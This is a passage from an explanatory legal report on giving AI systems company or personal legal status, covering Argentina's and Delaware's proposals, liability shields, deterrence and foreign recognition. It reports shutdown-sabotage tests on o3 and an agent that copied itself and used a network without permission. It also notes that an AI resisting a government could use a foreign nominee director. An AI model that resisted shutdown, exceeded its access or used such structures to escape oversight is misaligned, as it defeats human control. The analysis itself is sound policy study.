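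Banks are probably the larger obstacle. Since 2018, US banks have generally had to identify anyone who owns at least a quarter of a company that opens an account, as well as one human being with significant responsibility for managing it. A company that followed Bayern's steps would have nobody to name. Its founder could open the account before leaving the company, but the bank might later ask who was in charge. The company could avoid this problem by using bitcoin if its customers and suppliers accept it, but exchanges that turn bitcoin into dollars usually check identities too.

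Governments have also tried to find out who is behind companies. LoPucki thought Congress was unlikely to pass a bill requiring American companies to disclose who controls them. Congress did pass a disclosure law in January 2021, but in March 2025 the US Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States, so his pessimism was largely justified. Britain is stricter, requiring every company to have at least one human director and, since November 2025, new directors to prove their identity.

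A human front can satisfy all of these checks. LoPucki describes a large industry of *nominee directors*, who lend their names to companies and follow someone else's instructions. Two each held more than 4,000 directorships, according to a 2012 Guardian investigation. The practice is common even though directors in almost every country have a legal duty to act in the company's interest and not simply take orders. The contracts usually provide for an "authorised person" to send the instructions. If these come by email, a nominee might not know that software wrote them.

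Official evaluations in 2026, including those of the UK's AI Security Institute, found that the strongest AI agents could complete long technical tasks without help, though not reliably. These tasks are much harder than filling in a registration form or hiring a nominee online, but much easier than running a business unattended for years.

Using a front also gives up part of what Bayern's construction was meant to achieve. Bayern warns that a founder who stays on as the only member can normally rewrite the operating agreement and take the company's money. A nominee director may have less power, but a government can still question, fine or jail a nominee who lives within its reach. An AI system that wanted to resist a particular government would do better with a nominee in another country, preferably a country that rarely cooperates with that government's police.

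## What would the proposed laws in Argentina and Delaware give an AI?

Argentina and Delaware have drafted laws under which an AI system could run a company openly, without a nominee director or an unusual operating agreement. Under both proposals, the company would hold the rights, money and debts, and the AI would manage some or all of its business without becoming a legal person itself. Argentina's government hopes to attract technology companies with light rules, while Delaware's draft would permit only supervised trials.

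### Milei's article and the bill behind it

Milei presented his plan in an opinion article in the Financial Times in June 2026. According to a Reuters report of 3 July, carried by CNA, he described companies with no human staff, whose AI agents or robots would use "independent judgment in unpredictable environments". Stanciuc (2026), in *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans*, adds that such a company could sign contracts and hold assets, and would not need human shareholders.

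His government had already sent a bill to Congress. *Draft Bill to Structurally Reform the General Companies Law*, a summary by the Argentine law firm Marval, dates the bill to 29 May. The bill would replace the 1972 companies law. AI-run companies are a small part of it, alongside subjects ranging from electronic signatures to directors' terms.

The companies bill in the Senate, which contains the plan Milei described, is easy to confuse with two others. One is the "Súper RIGI", a package of incentives for large technology investments. La Gaceta's *Milei busca regular las empresas de IA y blockchain* reports that the government sent it to Congress a week before the companies bill, and FARN's *El Senado de remate* (2026), a joint paper by Argentine civil-society groups, also lists the two separately. The other is Cámara de Diputados' *Régimen de Modernización Societaria, Jurisdicción Ágil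 y Responsabilidad Humana*, a lower-house bill that would also regulate automated companies but that the government did not write.

The bill's central provision is article 14, quoted in MDZ's *Ley de Sociedades*. It defines an *automated company* as a company of any type covered by the law that does business through autonomous algorithms or AI agents, "without requiring employees or human resources for its ordinary operation" (in translation). An automated company would therefore be an ordinary company with a special label, and La Gaceta reports that its name would have to include the word "automatizada". The bill would also make the company liable, with its own assets, for any damage its AI systems cause to others.

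The definition mentions staff but not owners or directors, so a company could meet it while humans still owned and supervised it. Diego Duprat, a law professor who co-wrote the bill, told Reuters that automated companies already exist in some forms, such as supermarkets without cashiers. In elDiarioAR's *El Gobierno oficializa la reforma societaria que habilita que haya empresas*, an unnamed official imagines a more ambitious example, an algorithm that writes news articles and that newspapers hire as a company. Somebody developed it, but it now has no people in it and pays for any harm out of its own assets.

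### Does the Argentine bill require a human?

Press accounts disagree on whether Argentina's proposal would require human oversight of automated companies. According to Reuters, every automated company would need a human administrator to oversee its operations, who could use AI to make decisions but would have to supervise the results. However, iProfesional's *El Gobierno propone empresas sin empleados que podrán operar con inteligencia artificial* cites computer scientists at the University of Buenos Aires who concluded that the original text allowed boards of directors made up of AI agents.

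Part of the confusion may come from the bill's separate rules for blockchain-based organisations (DAOs), which Article 260 expressly requires to have human administrators. Stanciuc mentions a human promoter with unlimited liability, but that role also comes from the DAO rules. The promoter is liable only for obligations from before the company's registration, and is no longer liable to outsiders for them once the company is registered.

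The bill's original text probably left unclear whether an automated company needed a responsible human. In August, Patricia Bullrich, who leads the governing party in the Senate, announced that the party would amend the bill to require one, which would have been largely unnecessary if the bill had already settled the matter.

Under the Argentine bill, an automated company could have no human shareholders if another company owned it. An AI system could not own the shares itself, because the bill would not make it a legal person. La Gaceta reports that the bill would allow companies of every type to have a single owner, which is a much smaller change than allowing companies with no owner. According to El Cronista, current Argentine law does not recognise a company without persons behind it, but those persons can be other companies that humans represent.

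### Has Argentina passed it?

There is no known vote on the bill. Federico Sturzenegger, the minister for deregulation, defended it before a Senate committee on 24 June. El Litoral's *Sturzenegger defendió la reforma que abre la puerta a empresas con IA* reported that the meeting ended without the committee report that would normally send a bill to the full Senate. The committee returned to the bill in August and heard specialists with differing views, according to La Prensa's *El Senado retomó el debate sobre reforma de la Ley de Sociedades* (2026).

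The Senate held its last ordinary session of the year on 26 November. Neither Infobae's *Además de las leyes de Ludopatía I y II, el Senado aprobó* (2026) nor Perfil's *Vandalismo rural y bullying* mentions the companies bill in its report on the session, so the bill appears to be still pending in the Senate as of December 2026. Milei could put it before an extraordinary session, since the president sets the agenda for those. Otherwise, senators can take it up again in 2027.

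Little business seems to depend so far on whether Argentina's bill passes. A representative of the president's office told Reuters in July that no companies or investment commitments were connected to the bill. However, one corporate lawyer in Buenos Aires province had received more than a dozen inquiries about it.

### Harari's objection and Milei's answer

Harari replied to Milei in the Financial Times the same month, and Buenos Aires Herald's *Milei, Harari clash over ‘non-human companies’ as Argentina pushes AI legal framework* summarises both sides. Harari accepted that companies already have legal rights without being human. He objected that an AI system, unlike a human executive, cannot go to prison for what its company does, so it might take risks or exploit gaps in the law that would frighten a human director.

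He also warned that countries that recognise AI-run companies could end up with organisations that have great economic and political influence but no human directly responsible for their decisions. In this case, the state that recognises the companies could itself lose control, whereas at Davos he had warned of difficulties for a country that refused to recognise AI persons.

Milei replied in a statement from the president's office that he was surprised by the criticism, because Harari's book *Sapiens* had praised limited liability as an ingenious invention. He pointed out that nobody can imprison a company either, so legal systems punish them with fines, loss of assets and dissolution. He expected autonomous AI organisations to appear whether or not the law recognised them. If they were legal persons, the authorities could monitor them, fine them, seize their assets or close them down.

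The bill supports part of this. An automated company is liable with its own assets, so a court would have something to seize. It is also an ordinary company under another label, so the general rules on dissolution should apply to it. But this reasoning concerns companies, while Milei wrote of "giving legal personhood to AI agents", which the bill does not do. If a court dissolved the company, the AI agent would still exist and might be running another one.

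His claim about monitoring has less support in the bill, which generally aims to reduce official control. Alejandro Ramírez, the head of the companies inspectorate in Buenos Aires, told the Senate committee that the public register would stop being a "bureaucratic filter". Civil-society groups complain in FARN's paper that the reform would make it harder to tell who really owns a company. Companies could also submit their internal disputes to foreign law. The clearest identity check applies to blockchain organisations, which would have to identify and register their token holders.

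Harari's point about prison depends on whether the final law requires a human administrator, which is disputed. If it does, the authorities will have someone to question and, in a serious case, prosecute. If it allows a board of AI agents, he is right that nobody in charge could go to prison, although prosecutors might still pursue a human who set up the company to commit crimes.

Milei's answer on deterrence is weaker than his answer on legal powers. He wrote that bankruptcy, confiscation and liquidation could deter an AI agent "if" it "values its own survival, continuity, or resources". These penalties would not deter an agent that doesn't care about those things. An agent that cares a great deal about them has a reason to obey the law, but the same concern gives it a reason to hide its assets or resist being shut down.

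He also cited Isaac Asimov's *I, Robot* to argue that advanced AI systems might be cautious and predictable. In most of the book's stories, the robots' built-in rules produce unexpected behaviour. In the last one, the machines that manage the world economy have quietly taken control of humanity's future.

### Delaware's artificial intelligence company

Delaware's proposal is much more specific than Argentina's. The Delaware House of Representatives' *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), a 36-page draft dated 2 June, would create the *artificial intelligence company*, or AIC, which an AI agent would manage from day to day. AICs could exist only inside a *regulatory sandbox*, a supervised trial in which selected companies can receive exemptions from some rules.

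Each AIC would have exactly one owner, its *member*. The draft's definition of a member includes human beings, but only organisations formed under Delaware law, such as corporations or LLCs, could apply to the sandbox. The member must name a human representative, and the application must disclose any criminal convictions of the applicant and its key staff.

These rules would block both versions of Bayern's construction, because an AIC dissolves as soon as it has no member and one AIC cannot own another. An ordinary LLC that an AI secretly ran might still apply to become a member, but it would need approval from a committee that includes Delaware's secretary of state, attorney general and chief justice.

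The member must give the AIC enough cash to pay its debts and hold a minimum amount, which the secretary of state would set. The AI agent must make a signed record of every action it takes. The member must keep the AIC's business records for at least two years after the trial and let officials inspect them.

An AIC could test its product only on other organisations, because the draft's definition of a *counterparty* leaves out individuals. Before dealing with one, it must disclose the following:

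- the member's name and contact details, and its registration number
- that the member has protection from liability
- that Delaware does not endorse the product
- when the trial will end
- where to complain

The draft excludes banking but not other financial activities. An AIC might still trade securities or sell investment products if it complied with the laws on those activities, so the exclusion might not prevent the complicated financial products that Harari described at Davos.

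The sandbox would close 30 months after it started. Each trial would have to end within 24 months, and the act would expire 36 months after becoming law unless the legislature extended it.

### What the AI agent could do, and who could stop it

The AI agent could sign contracts, spend the company's money and rent computers. In a conflict with a government, it would therefore have indirect access to money and servers, but much less access to the courts. *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026), an article promoting the plan, says an AIC can sue and be sued "at the agent's direction". But under the draft law, only the member, who owns the company, may start a lawsuit to enforce the company's rights, so an AI agent that wanted to challenge a safety order would need the owner's cooperation.

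The draft also makes an AIC easier to sue. Many legal claims depend on what somebody knew or intended, which is hard to prove for software. Delaware would presume that an AI agent knows any fact it possesses or can derive from its training, and that it intended the reasonably foreseeable consequences of its acts. If an AI agent received a report that a machine was defective and then sold it, the buyer could rely on the presumption that the agent knew about the defect.

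An AIC's member can dissolve it at any time and can change the AI agent's abilities and training. A creditor, the secretary of state or the attorney general can ask the Court of Chancery, Delaware's business court, to dissolve the AIC if, for example, it acts unlawfully or runs short of capital.

The secretary of state, who would administer the sandbox, could immediately suspend or revoke a member's participation and order the AIC dissolved if she had reasonable grounds to believe that the member had broken the rules or was about to. Harm to "the interests of this State or its residents" would also be enough. The member could appeal to the sandbox committee, whose decision would be final under Delaware's ordinary rules for reviewing official decisions.

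Unusually for company law, applicants must swear that they are technically able to terminate the AI agent when the trial ends or when officials suspend it. The draft so provides for shutting down the software as well as the company, but it does not require anyone to delete the model's weights. If the member rents the model from a developer, other customers could keep using it.

An AI system trying to escape control would have little reason to choose the AIC form. The draft does not change the rules for ordinary LLCs, and if Bayern's reading of those rules is correct, an LLC already offers an AI more independence than an AIC would.

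### Does the AIC mainly protect its owner?

A company that uses an AI agent directly is normally responsible for how it uses the agent. If the company placed the agent in an AIC, its liability would be much narrower. The draft protects the member, who owns the AIC, from claims that the AIC was merely the member's instrument or agent, if the AIC had enough capital at the time. The AIC must also reimburse the member for the cost of most lawsuits brought against the member as owner. The AI agent gains no property from the arrangement, and any profits go to the member.

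The main criticism of the proposal is that it is presented as a way to hold AI accountable but most clearly benefits the AI's owner. The disclosure rules partly answer this criticism, because a business that deals with an AIC knows what it is accepting and can ask for insurance or a guarantee. But the rules don't help people who never dealt with the AIC. If its AI agent accidentally shut down a stranger's computer systems, that person would have had no warning and no chance to negotiate.

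Despite this protection, the member is liable if it used the AIC for fraud or a wilful violation of law, which includes conduct it should have known was illegal. It is also liable if it knowingly or carelessly let the AIC do business outside its stated purpose.

A less obvious limit is the member's duty to keep the AIC adequately capitalised, which means its assets must exceed all its liabilities plus the minimum capital. If a court ordered an AIC with $1 million in assets to pay $5 million in damages, the draft, read literally, would require the member to cover the shortfall, and the injured party could enforce that duty. That would remove most of the member's protection from liability. Yet under another section, the member is not personally liable for the AIC's debts "by way of contribution or otherwise". Legislators or a court would have to resolve this conflict.

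### The case for the AIC, and its prospects

The AIC's two most prominent advocates have a stake in it. John Nay is chief executive of Norm Ai, which leads the partnership developing the framework. Patibanda-Sanchez, as secretary of state, would chair the sandbox committee, appoint two of its ten voting members and set the minimum capital.

Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez make an argument similar to Milei's. They think that AI agents will trade whether or not the law provides for them, and that a recognised company gives injured parties someone to sue. They expect the activity to move offshore, onto anonymous infrastructure that no court can reach, if the United States does not recognise such companies.

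The first part of this is persuasive, and Delaware's draft supports it by requiring much more supervision than Argentina's bill seems to. The part about moving offshore is less convincing, because a business that wants anonymity is unlikely to apply for a programme that requires records, human contacts and proof of capital. The AIC could attract cautious businesses that would otherwise wait, but it would not by itself bring evasive ones under supervision.

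The draft has not become law. Its sponsors wrote it for the previous two-year legislature, so they will probably have to introduce it again when the new one meets in January 2027. It would need votes from three-fifths of the members of each house, because it imposes a tax and fees.

Neither proposal could require another country to admit these companies. Delaware's draft would let officials make agreements with foreign regulators so that participants could operate abroad. It would also let officials share a participant's records with foreign regulators that have authority over that participant, which could help a state that objects to the company.

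| | Argentina's automated company | Delaware's AIC |
|---|---|---|
| **Is a human required?** | Accounts of the original text conflict. The governing party has said it will require responsible humans. | Yes, as the member's representative. An AI agent manages the company. |
| **Who is liable?** | The company, with its own assets. | The company. The member is also liable in cases such as fraud, and may have to add capital. |
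| **Who can stop the company?** | Probably its owners or a court, under general company law. | The member, the secretary of state, the sandbox committee or the Court of Chancery. |
| **Can it act abroad?** | Probably, like other Argentine companies, where foreign law allows. | Possibly, under agreements between Delaware and foreign regulators. |

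## Who pays and who is punished when an AI with legal status does harm?

When an AI system harms someone today, the victim has to sue people or companies, because the law treats the system as an object. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (Alexander, Simon and Pinard, 2025) compares this to the law on dogs. When a dog bites someone, any liability falls on its owner. Courts treat self-driving technology the same way. In *Benavides v. Tesla* (2025), a Florida jury divided the blame for a fatal crash between Tesla and the driver, who had been using Tesla's Autopilot system.

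Legal status would give the victim another possible defendant, either the AI itself or a company it runs. That helps only if the new defendant has money, and it can make the victim worse off if the old defendants are no longer liable.

### How legal status can shield the people behind an AI

Suppose a warehouse firm lets an AI agent handle its chemicals, and the agent's mistake poisons a neighbour. The neighbour can sue the firm, and perhaps the agent's developer. If the firm had put the agent in a separate company, the neighbour would normally have to sue that company, and the firm would lose only what it had invested in it. A statute that made the AI a legal person could make the AI liable instead of its developer and user.

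Chesterman thinks personhood risks "reversing accountability". Its advocates want to close gaps in responsibility, but people could use it to shift blame onto an artificial defendant.

Under limited liability, victims bear any harm that exceeds what the company can pay. If a company with $100,000 causes $2 million of harm, its victims bear $1.9 million. Valaquenta, in *Of Equitable Liability*, regards this limit on liability as free insurance for shareholders and would make them buy the protection from regulated underwriters at a market price.

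If an AI's autonomy shielded its developer from liability, developers would also have a reason to build and release more autonomous systems. *Examining Batenka’s Legal Personhood Framework for Models*, a forum post, considers a scale on which more autonomous systems get more personhood. Under that scheme, a developer could be liable if one of today's models told a user how to take down the local electrical grid, but might not be if a more autonomous model did the same.

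Owners' protection from a company's liabilities has limits. Courts can "pierce the corporate veil" and hold owners liable for what the company did, for example if they used it for fraud. Owners are also liable for their own wrongdoing, such as ordering the company to break the law. Rhee (2026), in *Do AIs Dream of Electric Duties?*, expects that owners will have a reason to monitor an AI manager closely if they could be liable to outsiders. Stronger protection from liability weakens that reason.

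### One company or a hundred

Claudio Zucca, of the European Investment Bank, has analysed how well capital requirements would protect victims of harm by AI entities. According to the abstract of his paper, reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026), these entities cost almost nothing to create, so an owner can split one business among many poorly funded ones. Zucca also argues that many of them run on the same model, so one defect can make them all cause harm at once.

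An example with invented figures shows both effects. An owner has 100 delivery robots that use the same AI model, and $10 million to pay claims. The owner can put everything in one company, or set up 100 companies with one robot and $100,000 each. Every accident injures one person and causes $2 million of harm. Nobody has insurance, and the courts respect the separation between companies.

| Robots that cause an accident | Total harm | Each victim recovers from one large company | Each victim recovers from a separate small company |
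|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2 million | $2 million (100%) | $100,000 (5%) |
| 10 | $20 million | $1 million (50%) | $100,000 (5%) |
| 100 | $200 million | $100,000 (5%) | $100,000 (5%) |

The owner has set aside the same total in both cases, but someone harmed by a small company loses $1.9 million after a single accident. A law requiring every company to hold $100,000 would not help, because each already does. Any minimum that applies to each entity separately, as in Delaware's draft, has this weakness if one owner can set up many entities.

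Splitting the business also gives the owner less reason to pay for safety. Suppose there is a 10% chance each year that one robot has an accident, and a $50,000 upgrade would halve it. The upgrade prevents $100,000 of expected harm a year. The large company would save that amount in damages, so it should buy the upgrade, but the owner of the small companies would save only $5,000, which is less than the upgrade costs.

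Owners split up businesses to limit their liability long before AI. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), a New York taxi owner divided his business among ten companies, each with two cabs and the $10,000 of insurance that the law required. The state's highest court refused to hold him personally liable to an injured pedestrian on the facts alleged. Zucca finds that splitting a business into entities of a few units each preserves most of the liability shield. AI could make the tactic much cheaper, because each company would no longer need its own human manager.

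In the last row of the table, how the owner organised the business makes no difference. A hundred independent accidents in one year would be almost impossible, but a bad update to the shared model could cause that many. Pooling risks, as insurers do, doesn't help much if all the accidents happen together. The developer's incentive then matters most, because the developer can find and fix the defect. Zucca says that under current rules developers bear only a small fraction of the harm their defects cause.

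Zucca compares the arrangement to a securitisation, in which a lender bundles its loans and sells the right to the repayments. Securitisation rules require the lender to keep at least 5% of the risk, so that it still has a reason to make good loans. In the last row, the victims are left with $190 million unpaid, and a developer who had to cover 5% of that would pay $9.5 million. He concludes that for the developer to take efficient care, it would have to cover nearly all of the unpaid amount, and bear the full harm if nobody can observe its safety work.

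Rules designed to keep companies solvent can fail to prevent this problem. European insurers, for example, must hold enough capital to survive a year with 99.5% probability. If the shared defect had a 0.3% chance of occurring each year, a company could meet that standard while ignoring the defect. The expected harm would be $600,000 a year, but a company with $10 million would expect to lose only $30,000.

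### Zucca's remedy

Zucca thinks limited liability for AI entities can work under three conditions. The law would add together the liability of all entities under common control. Developers would be liable for harm caused by defects in their models and would hold capital to pay for it. Regulators would judge capital rules by whether they encourage care as well as whether they keep companies solvent.

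The first condition would solve the problem in the first row of the table, because the victim could also claim against the other 99 companies. It would not help in the last row, where all the companies together have only $10 million. The second condition would help there if the developer had enough money.

Both conditions seem hard to enforce across borders. A court has to find out who controls the companies before it can add up their liabilities, and the nominee directors LoPucki describes exist to hide that. If the companies without members that Bayern describes are valid, they may have no controller. The developer of a freely downloadable model might be abroad or have little money. Courts would also have to distinguish defects in a model from bad decisions about how to use it. Developers facing very large claims might withhold useful models.

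### Would penalties deter an AI?

Liability compensates victims, but the threat of paying damages or going to prison also makes people more careful. The law firm Trowers & Hamlins points out that English law can hold directors personally liable if they keep trading when insolvency is unavoidable, and can disqualify or prosecute them. An AI could not go to prison, as Harari pointed out in objecting to Milei's plan, which leaves bankruptcy as the main threat.

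Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, think penalties could deter AI agents even if the agents feel nothing. An agent that pursues a goal already adjusts its plans when a tool is slow or expensive. A competent agent should likewise avoid breaking the law if it would lose money or computing power that it needs for its goal. This argument requires the agent to have fairly stable goals, know about the penalty and expect to be caught.

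A fine works best on an agent that needs its money for a long-term goal. It has little effect on an agent whose task ends within hours, because a court might take two years to impose it. Under Arbel and colleagues' proposal, humans own the company and can take its profits, so a fine would mostly hurt the owners unless they let the agent spend some of the money on its own goals. Arbel and colleagues suggest that owners might do this for successful agents, as a kind of salary, but concede that owners would not be naturally inclined to.

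When a company is dissolved, a human manager usually loses their job. An AI manager's weights would survive, and another company could run them. Dissolution would still be a serious threat if the AI needed that particular company's money or contracts to reach its goal, but a much weaker one if it only wanted some copy of itself to reach the goal.

Experiments suggest that some models react to this difference. Arbel and colleagues cite tests by Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. Models that already resisted shutdown did so more often when told that they had no other copy and would never run again. These 2025 tests only show how those models behaved in an artificial setting, but they give some support to the worry that threatening an AI with dissolution could lead it to resist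 instead of obey.

*Suspension* would hurt an agent with a deadline, but one indifferent to delay would lose little. Its more reliable benefit is preventing the system from causing more harm while officials investigate. This works even if the threat of suspension did not deter the system, provided that officials can reach every relevant copy.

Any penalty can also encourage cheating. Trowers & Hamlins note that Harari cited another Palisade study, in which models from OpenAI and DeepSeek exploited their environment when they were likely to lose a competitive task. An AI manager facing a ruinous fine might similarly try to hide the evidence, as human managers do, though human managers can go to prison for it.

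Nobody yet knows how well legal penalties would work on AI agents. Arbel and colleagues built an online simulation in which real language models change their behaviour as the legal payoffs change. This is some evidence that models can take a stated penalty into account. The simulation doesn't show that an agent running a business for months would remember a remote penalty or give it enough weight. Developers could train models to obey the law even when they would gain by breaking it, and this might matter more than any fine.

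Punishment can also express blame. Chesterman worries that AI personhood would produce "responsibility without retribution", because a court could name a guilty party but nobody would suffer for what happened. Some victims would find that unsatisfactory even if they were fully compensated.

### Which copy acted?

Punishing one AI agent cannot deter a different one. Arbel and colleagues illustrate this with identical twins, Anna and Betty. Whenever either misbehaves, Anna gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna will not deter Betty. If the twins share all their goals and don't mind which of them succeeds, Anna may confess to Betty's crimes so that Betty can carry on. The law therefore has to treat them as two agents in the first case and as one in the second.

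One copy of an AI model might care only that somebody helps the user, while another might want to be the one that helps. Agents also work in temporary groups. In Arbel and colleagues' main example, a person asks an AI assistant to improve a slow internet connection. It creates 17 copies of itself and consults models from other companies. Three months later, the FBI arrives because one of these agents used a defence contractor's network without permission. Some of the agents no longer exist, and none of the developers can say who launched the agent that approved the connection.

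Courts need to know which human was responsible for the agent, which Arbel and colleagues call *thin* identity. They also need to know which AI systems share the same goals and so count as one agent for penalties. This *thick* identity is much harder to establish, because nobody can reliably read a model's goals from its weights.

Their solution is the *algorithmic corporation*, or A-corp, a company that AI systems run and identifiable humans own. It would work as follows:

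1. The owners register the company and disclose who they are. A public registry lists the company's digital keys.
2. The owners give a master key to an AI manager, which can sign contracts and spend the company's money.
3. The manager issues limited permissions to other agents. One agent might be able to spend up to $100, while another can only read the network settings.
4. Whoever deals with an agent checks its permission against the registry, much as a shop checks a credit card.
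5. The law attributes every action under a valid key to the company, which cannot escape liability by blaming one of its agents.

In the internet example, investigators could trace the approval to a key, then to a company and its owners. They would not have to decide whether the 17 copies were one agent or 17.

Arbel and colleagues expect thick identity to follow from competition. An AI manager that gives broad permissions to agents with different goals will lose the company's money to them, so it has a reason to share control only with agents that want the same things. Companies whose managers choose badly will go bankrupt. This is plausible for agents that waste or steal money, but competition would not remove a well-organised company that makes money by harming strangers unless the law also caught it.

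The keys cannot identify an agent that acts without one. Arbel and colleagues accept that voluntary registration would not be enough, and they would eventually require AI agents that act in public to use an A-corp. Businesses would have to check agents' credentials or face severe penalties. Agents outside the system would then struggle to buy computing power from lawful sellers, though an agent that broke into computers would not need to buy it.

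They favour limited liability for A-corp owners by default, but would let courts readily pierce the corporate veil and hold owners personally liable. In a footnote, they doubt that AI systems would set up a new A-corp for every copy, because registration and capital cost money and a fragmented business is awkward to run. Zucca, who is writing about owners setting up new entities, assumes that doing so costs almost nothing. He is probably closer to right about the cost, since software can fill in the forms and coordinate the companies. But the registry would make his remedy much easier to apply, because a court could look up every A-corp with the same owner and add up their liabilities.

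### Fictional personhood or legal identity

All these remedies depend on the AI's legal status working like a company's. Alexander, Simon and Pinard call this kind of status *fictional* personhood and contrast it with *legal identity*, the term in international law for recognition as a natural person. Legal identity brings basic rights that a state cannot withdraw for convenience, such as the right to life, due process and freedom from slavery.

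Alexander and colleagues warn against treating fictional personhood, the kind a company has, as a step towards natural personhood, because no legal process turns a company into a natural person. They also stress that a fictional person connected to an AI is not the AI itself.

The choice would greatly affect victims, though the consequences described here are inferences from the rights on the list. Nobody could own an AI with legal identity, so it would have no shareholders whom a court could hold liable by piercing the corporate veil. A state could not end the AI's existence for running short of capital. Someone it injured would be in much the same position as a person injured by an adult with no savings, and would recover little unless an employer or insurer was also liable.

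Alexander and colleagues would keep treating today's AI systems as objects in law. For a few hypothetical future systems with human-like abilities, they tentatively prefer legal identity, because they think it would make the law more coherent than the alternatives would. They judge fictional personhood for such systems to be neither durable nor fit for purpose. Arbel and colleagues ask which legal arrangement would make an AI behave well, rather than what it deserves. The company model has a clear advantage for compensating victims, because a court can look past the company to the people behind it.

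### When no human can be found

The best argument for giving an AI some legal status is that sometimes no human can be made to pay for the harm it does. The user might be dead, bankrupt or in a country that doesn't cooperate. Or nobody may be at fault, because the AI did something its developer and user could not reasonably have foreseen. Lawyers call this a *responsibility gap*, and *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* proposes limited personhood to fill it. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) similarly suggests creating a target the law can sanction, without first settling what an AI really is.

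In the robot example, a victim who can sue a small company gets $100,000. If the owner has disappeared and there is no company, the victim might get nothing. A victim is better off with a poorly funded defendant than with no defendant, and would be much better off with one that has compulsory insurance.

Other legal tools can address some of this harm without making an AI a legal person. A legislature can hold whoever deploys a system liable even if they were not at fault, or require insurance before anyone runs it. Courts can also act against property whose owner is unknown. Alexander and colleagues mention *United States v. 422 Casks of Wine* (1828), in which the casks were named as the defendant but did not become legal persons. A court could perhaps seize an abandoned AI system's servers or bitcoin in the same way, if it could reach them.

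A middle position would let victims sue the AI entity without releasing anyone else from liability. In *Beyond Personhood*, Baeyaert proposes limited recognition for AI in fields such as finance and medical diagnosis, with humans remaining ultimately accountable. A victim could then claim against the entity first and seek the rest from its developer or user if they were at fault. But a host state that wanted to attract AI companies would have a reason to offer owners more protection, especially if most likely victims lived abroad.

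## Must other countries accept the status, and does it shield an AI from their law?

A host state decides what legal effect an AI's status has within its own territory. If the AI, or a company it runs, harms someone in another country, the victim will usually sue at home, and the courts there decide how much of the host state's law to accept.

Chesterman thinks, in a prediction of only half a sentence, that other countries would accept the status itself. This seems to rest on the fact that states have already given legal personality to Indian temples, a New Zealand river and the whole ecosystem of Ecuador. He adds that recognition as a person "remains in the gift of the state". That explains why one state can grant the status, but not why a second state should honour it, since the second state is equally free to withhold recognition.

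An English case supports the prediction better. In 1976 a labourer in Tamil Nadu dug up a bronze statue of the god Shiva near a ruined temple. It passed through dealers to a Canadian company, Bumper Development, and the London police later seized it. The temple claimed it back through a human representative. English law doesn't treat a building as a person, but Indian law can. In 1991 the Court of Appeal respected Indian law by letting the temple sue, and the temple won. Turner's *Robot Rules* (2019) cites the case in a chapter on legal personality for AI.

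The temple only wanted its stolen property back, and its claim conflicted with no English policy. A court might be less generous to an AI system that the court's own government was trying to shut down.

### Two rules for foreign companies

AI-run companies would gain recognition abroad more easily than AI persons, because courts routinely recognise foreign companies, even though no worldwide treaty obliges them to. Under the *incorporation rule*, which Britain, the United States and the Netherlands follow, a company exists if it exists under the law of the state that registered it. It needs no other link to that state, whereas *Nottebohm* let Guatemala disregard a man's naturalisation in Liechtenstein because his ties to that country were weak.

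Under the *real-seat rule*, a company's legal existence depends on the law of the place where people actually run it. Germany traditionally followed this rule. If the managers of a Jersey company worked in Munich, German courts applied German requirements, which the company normally didn't meet. Germany's highest civil court defended the rule by arguing that founders could otherwise choose the law that suited them best and so avoid German protections for creditors, employees and minority shareholders.

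The real-seat rule is awkward to apply to an AI-run company. If a model on servers in Frankfurt and Singapore makes all the decisions, it isn't obvious where the company is run. A participant in a 2002 European case had already argued that the seat was getting harder to find, because a computerised economy had less and less need for decision-makers to be physically present.

Germany still applies the rule to many companies from outside the European Union. In 2008 its highest civil court treated a Swiss company run from Germany as a German partnership, whose members are personally liable for its debts. If a court treated a company built on Bayern's plan the same way, it would find no members to hold liable. It might decide that the company didn't exist, or look for whoever had set it up.

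American companies are an exception, because a 1954 treaty between Germany and the United States requires each country to recognise the other's companies. German courts have applied it to American companies run from Germany. A Delaware company with an AI manager could probably rely on the treaty too.

Under either rule, a court can use the *public-policy exception* to refuse to apply foreign law that offends basic principles of its own legal system. In 1772, for example, an English court freed James Somerset, whom a customs official had bought in Virginia, because English law did not support slavery. A country that had decided AI systems must never be persons could use the exception against an AI that itself claimed to be a person. The exception would be harder to use against a company managed by an AI, since the company's papers would look like any other company's and the objection would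 be to its manager.

### Centros, Überseering and Inspire Art

EU law requires member states to recognize each other's companies. The EU treaties give companies *freedom of establishment*, the right to set up and do business in any member state, and three judgments show how far that right extends.

The first is the European Court of Justice's *Centros Ltd v Erhvervs* (1999). A Danish couple, the Brydes, registered a company in England with a share capital of £100, which they never paid in. Its registered office was a friend's home, and it never traded in Britain. The Brydes wanted to do business in Denmark without putting up the 200,000 kroner that Danish law required of a new company, so they asked to register a Danish branch. The Danish authorities refused, but the court ruled that they had to register the branch, because choosing the member state with the least restrictive company law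 is not in itself an abuse.

The European Court of Justice's *Überseering BV v Nordic Construction Company Baumanagement GmbH (NCC)* (2002) concerned the real-seat rule. Überseering, a Dutch company that owned a garage and a motel in Düsseldorf, sued a builder for about 1.16 million marks over defective paintwork. Two Germans living in Düsseldorf had bought all its shares. The German courts concluded that the company's centre of administration had moved to Germany, where it had never incorporated, so it had no legal capacity and could not sue. Meanwhile, another German court had ordered Überseering to pay its architects.

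The European court held that Germany had to recognise Überseering as a Dutch company and let it sue. Protecting creditors, employees, minority shareholders or the tax authorities might justify some restrictions on a foreign company, but not a refusal to accept that it exists.

In the third judgment, *Case C-167/01* (2003), usually called *Inspire Art*, the Netherlands accepted that an English company existed but required its Dutch branch to register and trade as a "formally foreign company". Dutch law also imposed minimum capital on such companies and made their directors liable if the capital fell short. The court rejected these requirements. According to *At Long Last* (2004), a commentary on the case, a company may do all its business outside the state that formed it and keep its freedom of establishment, unless the authorities prove abuse in the particular case.

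According to *Centros and European Company Law*, an article from the European company law research network ECGI, member states can in practice no longer apply the real-seat rule to one another's companies. Tens of thousands of German businesses registered as English companies over the next few years, so founders do use such openings when registration is cheap.

### Burri's free movement of algorithms

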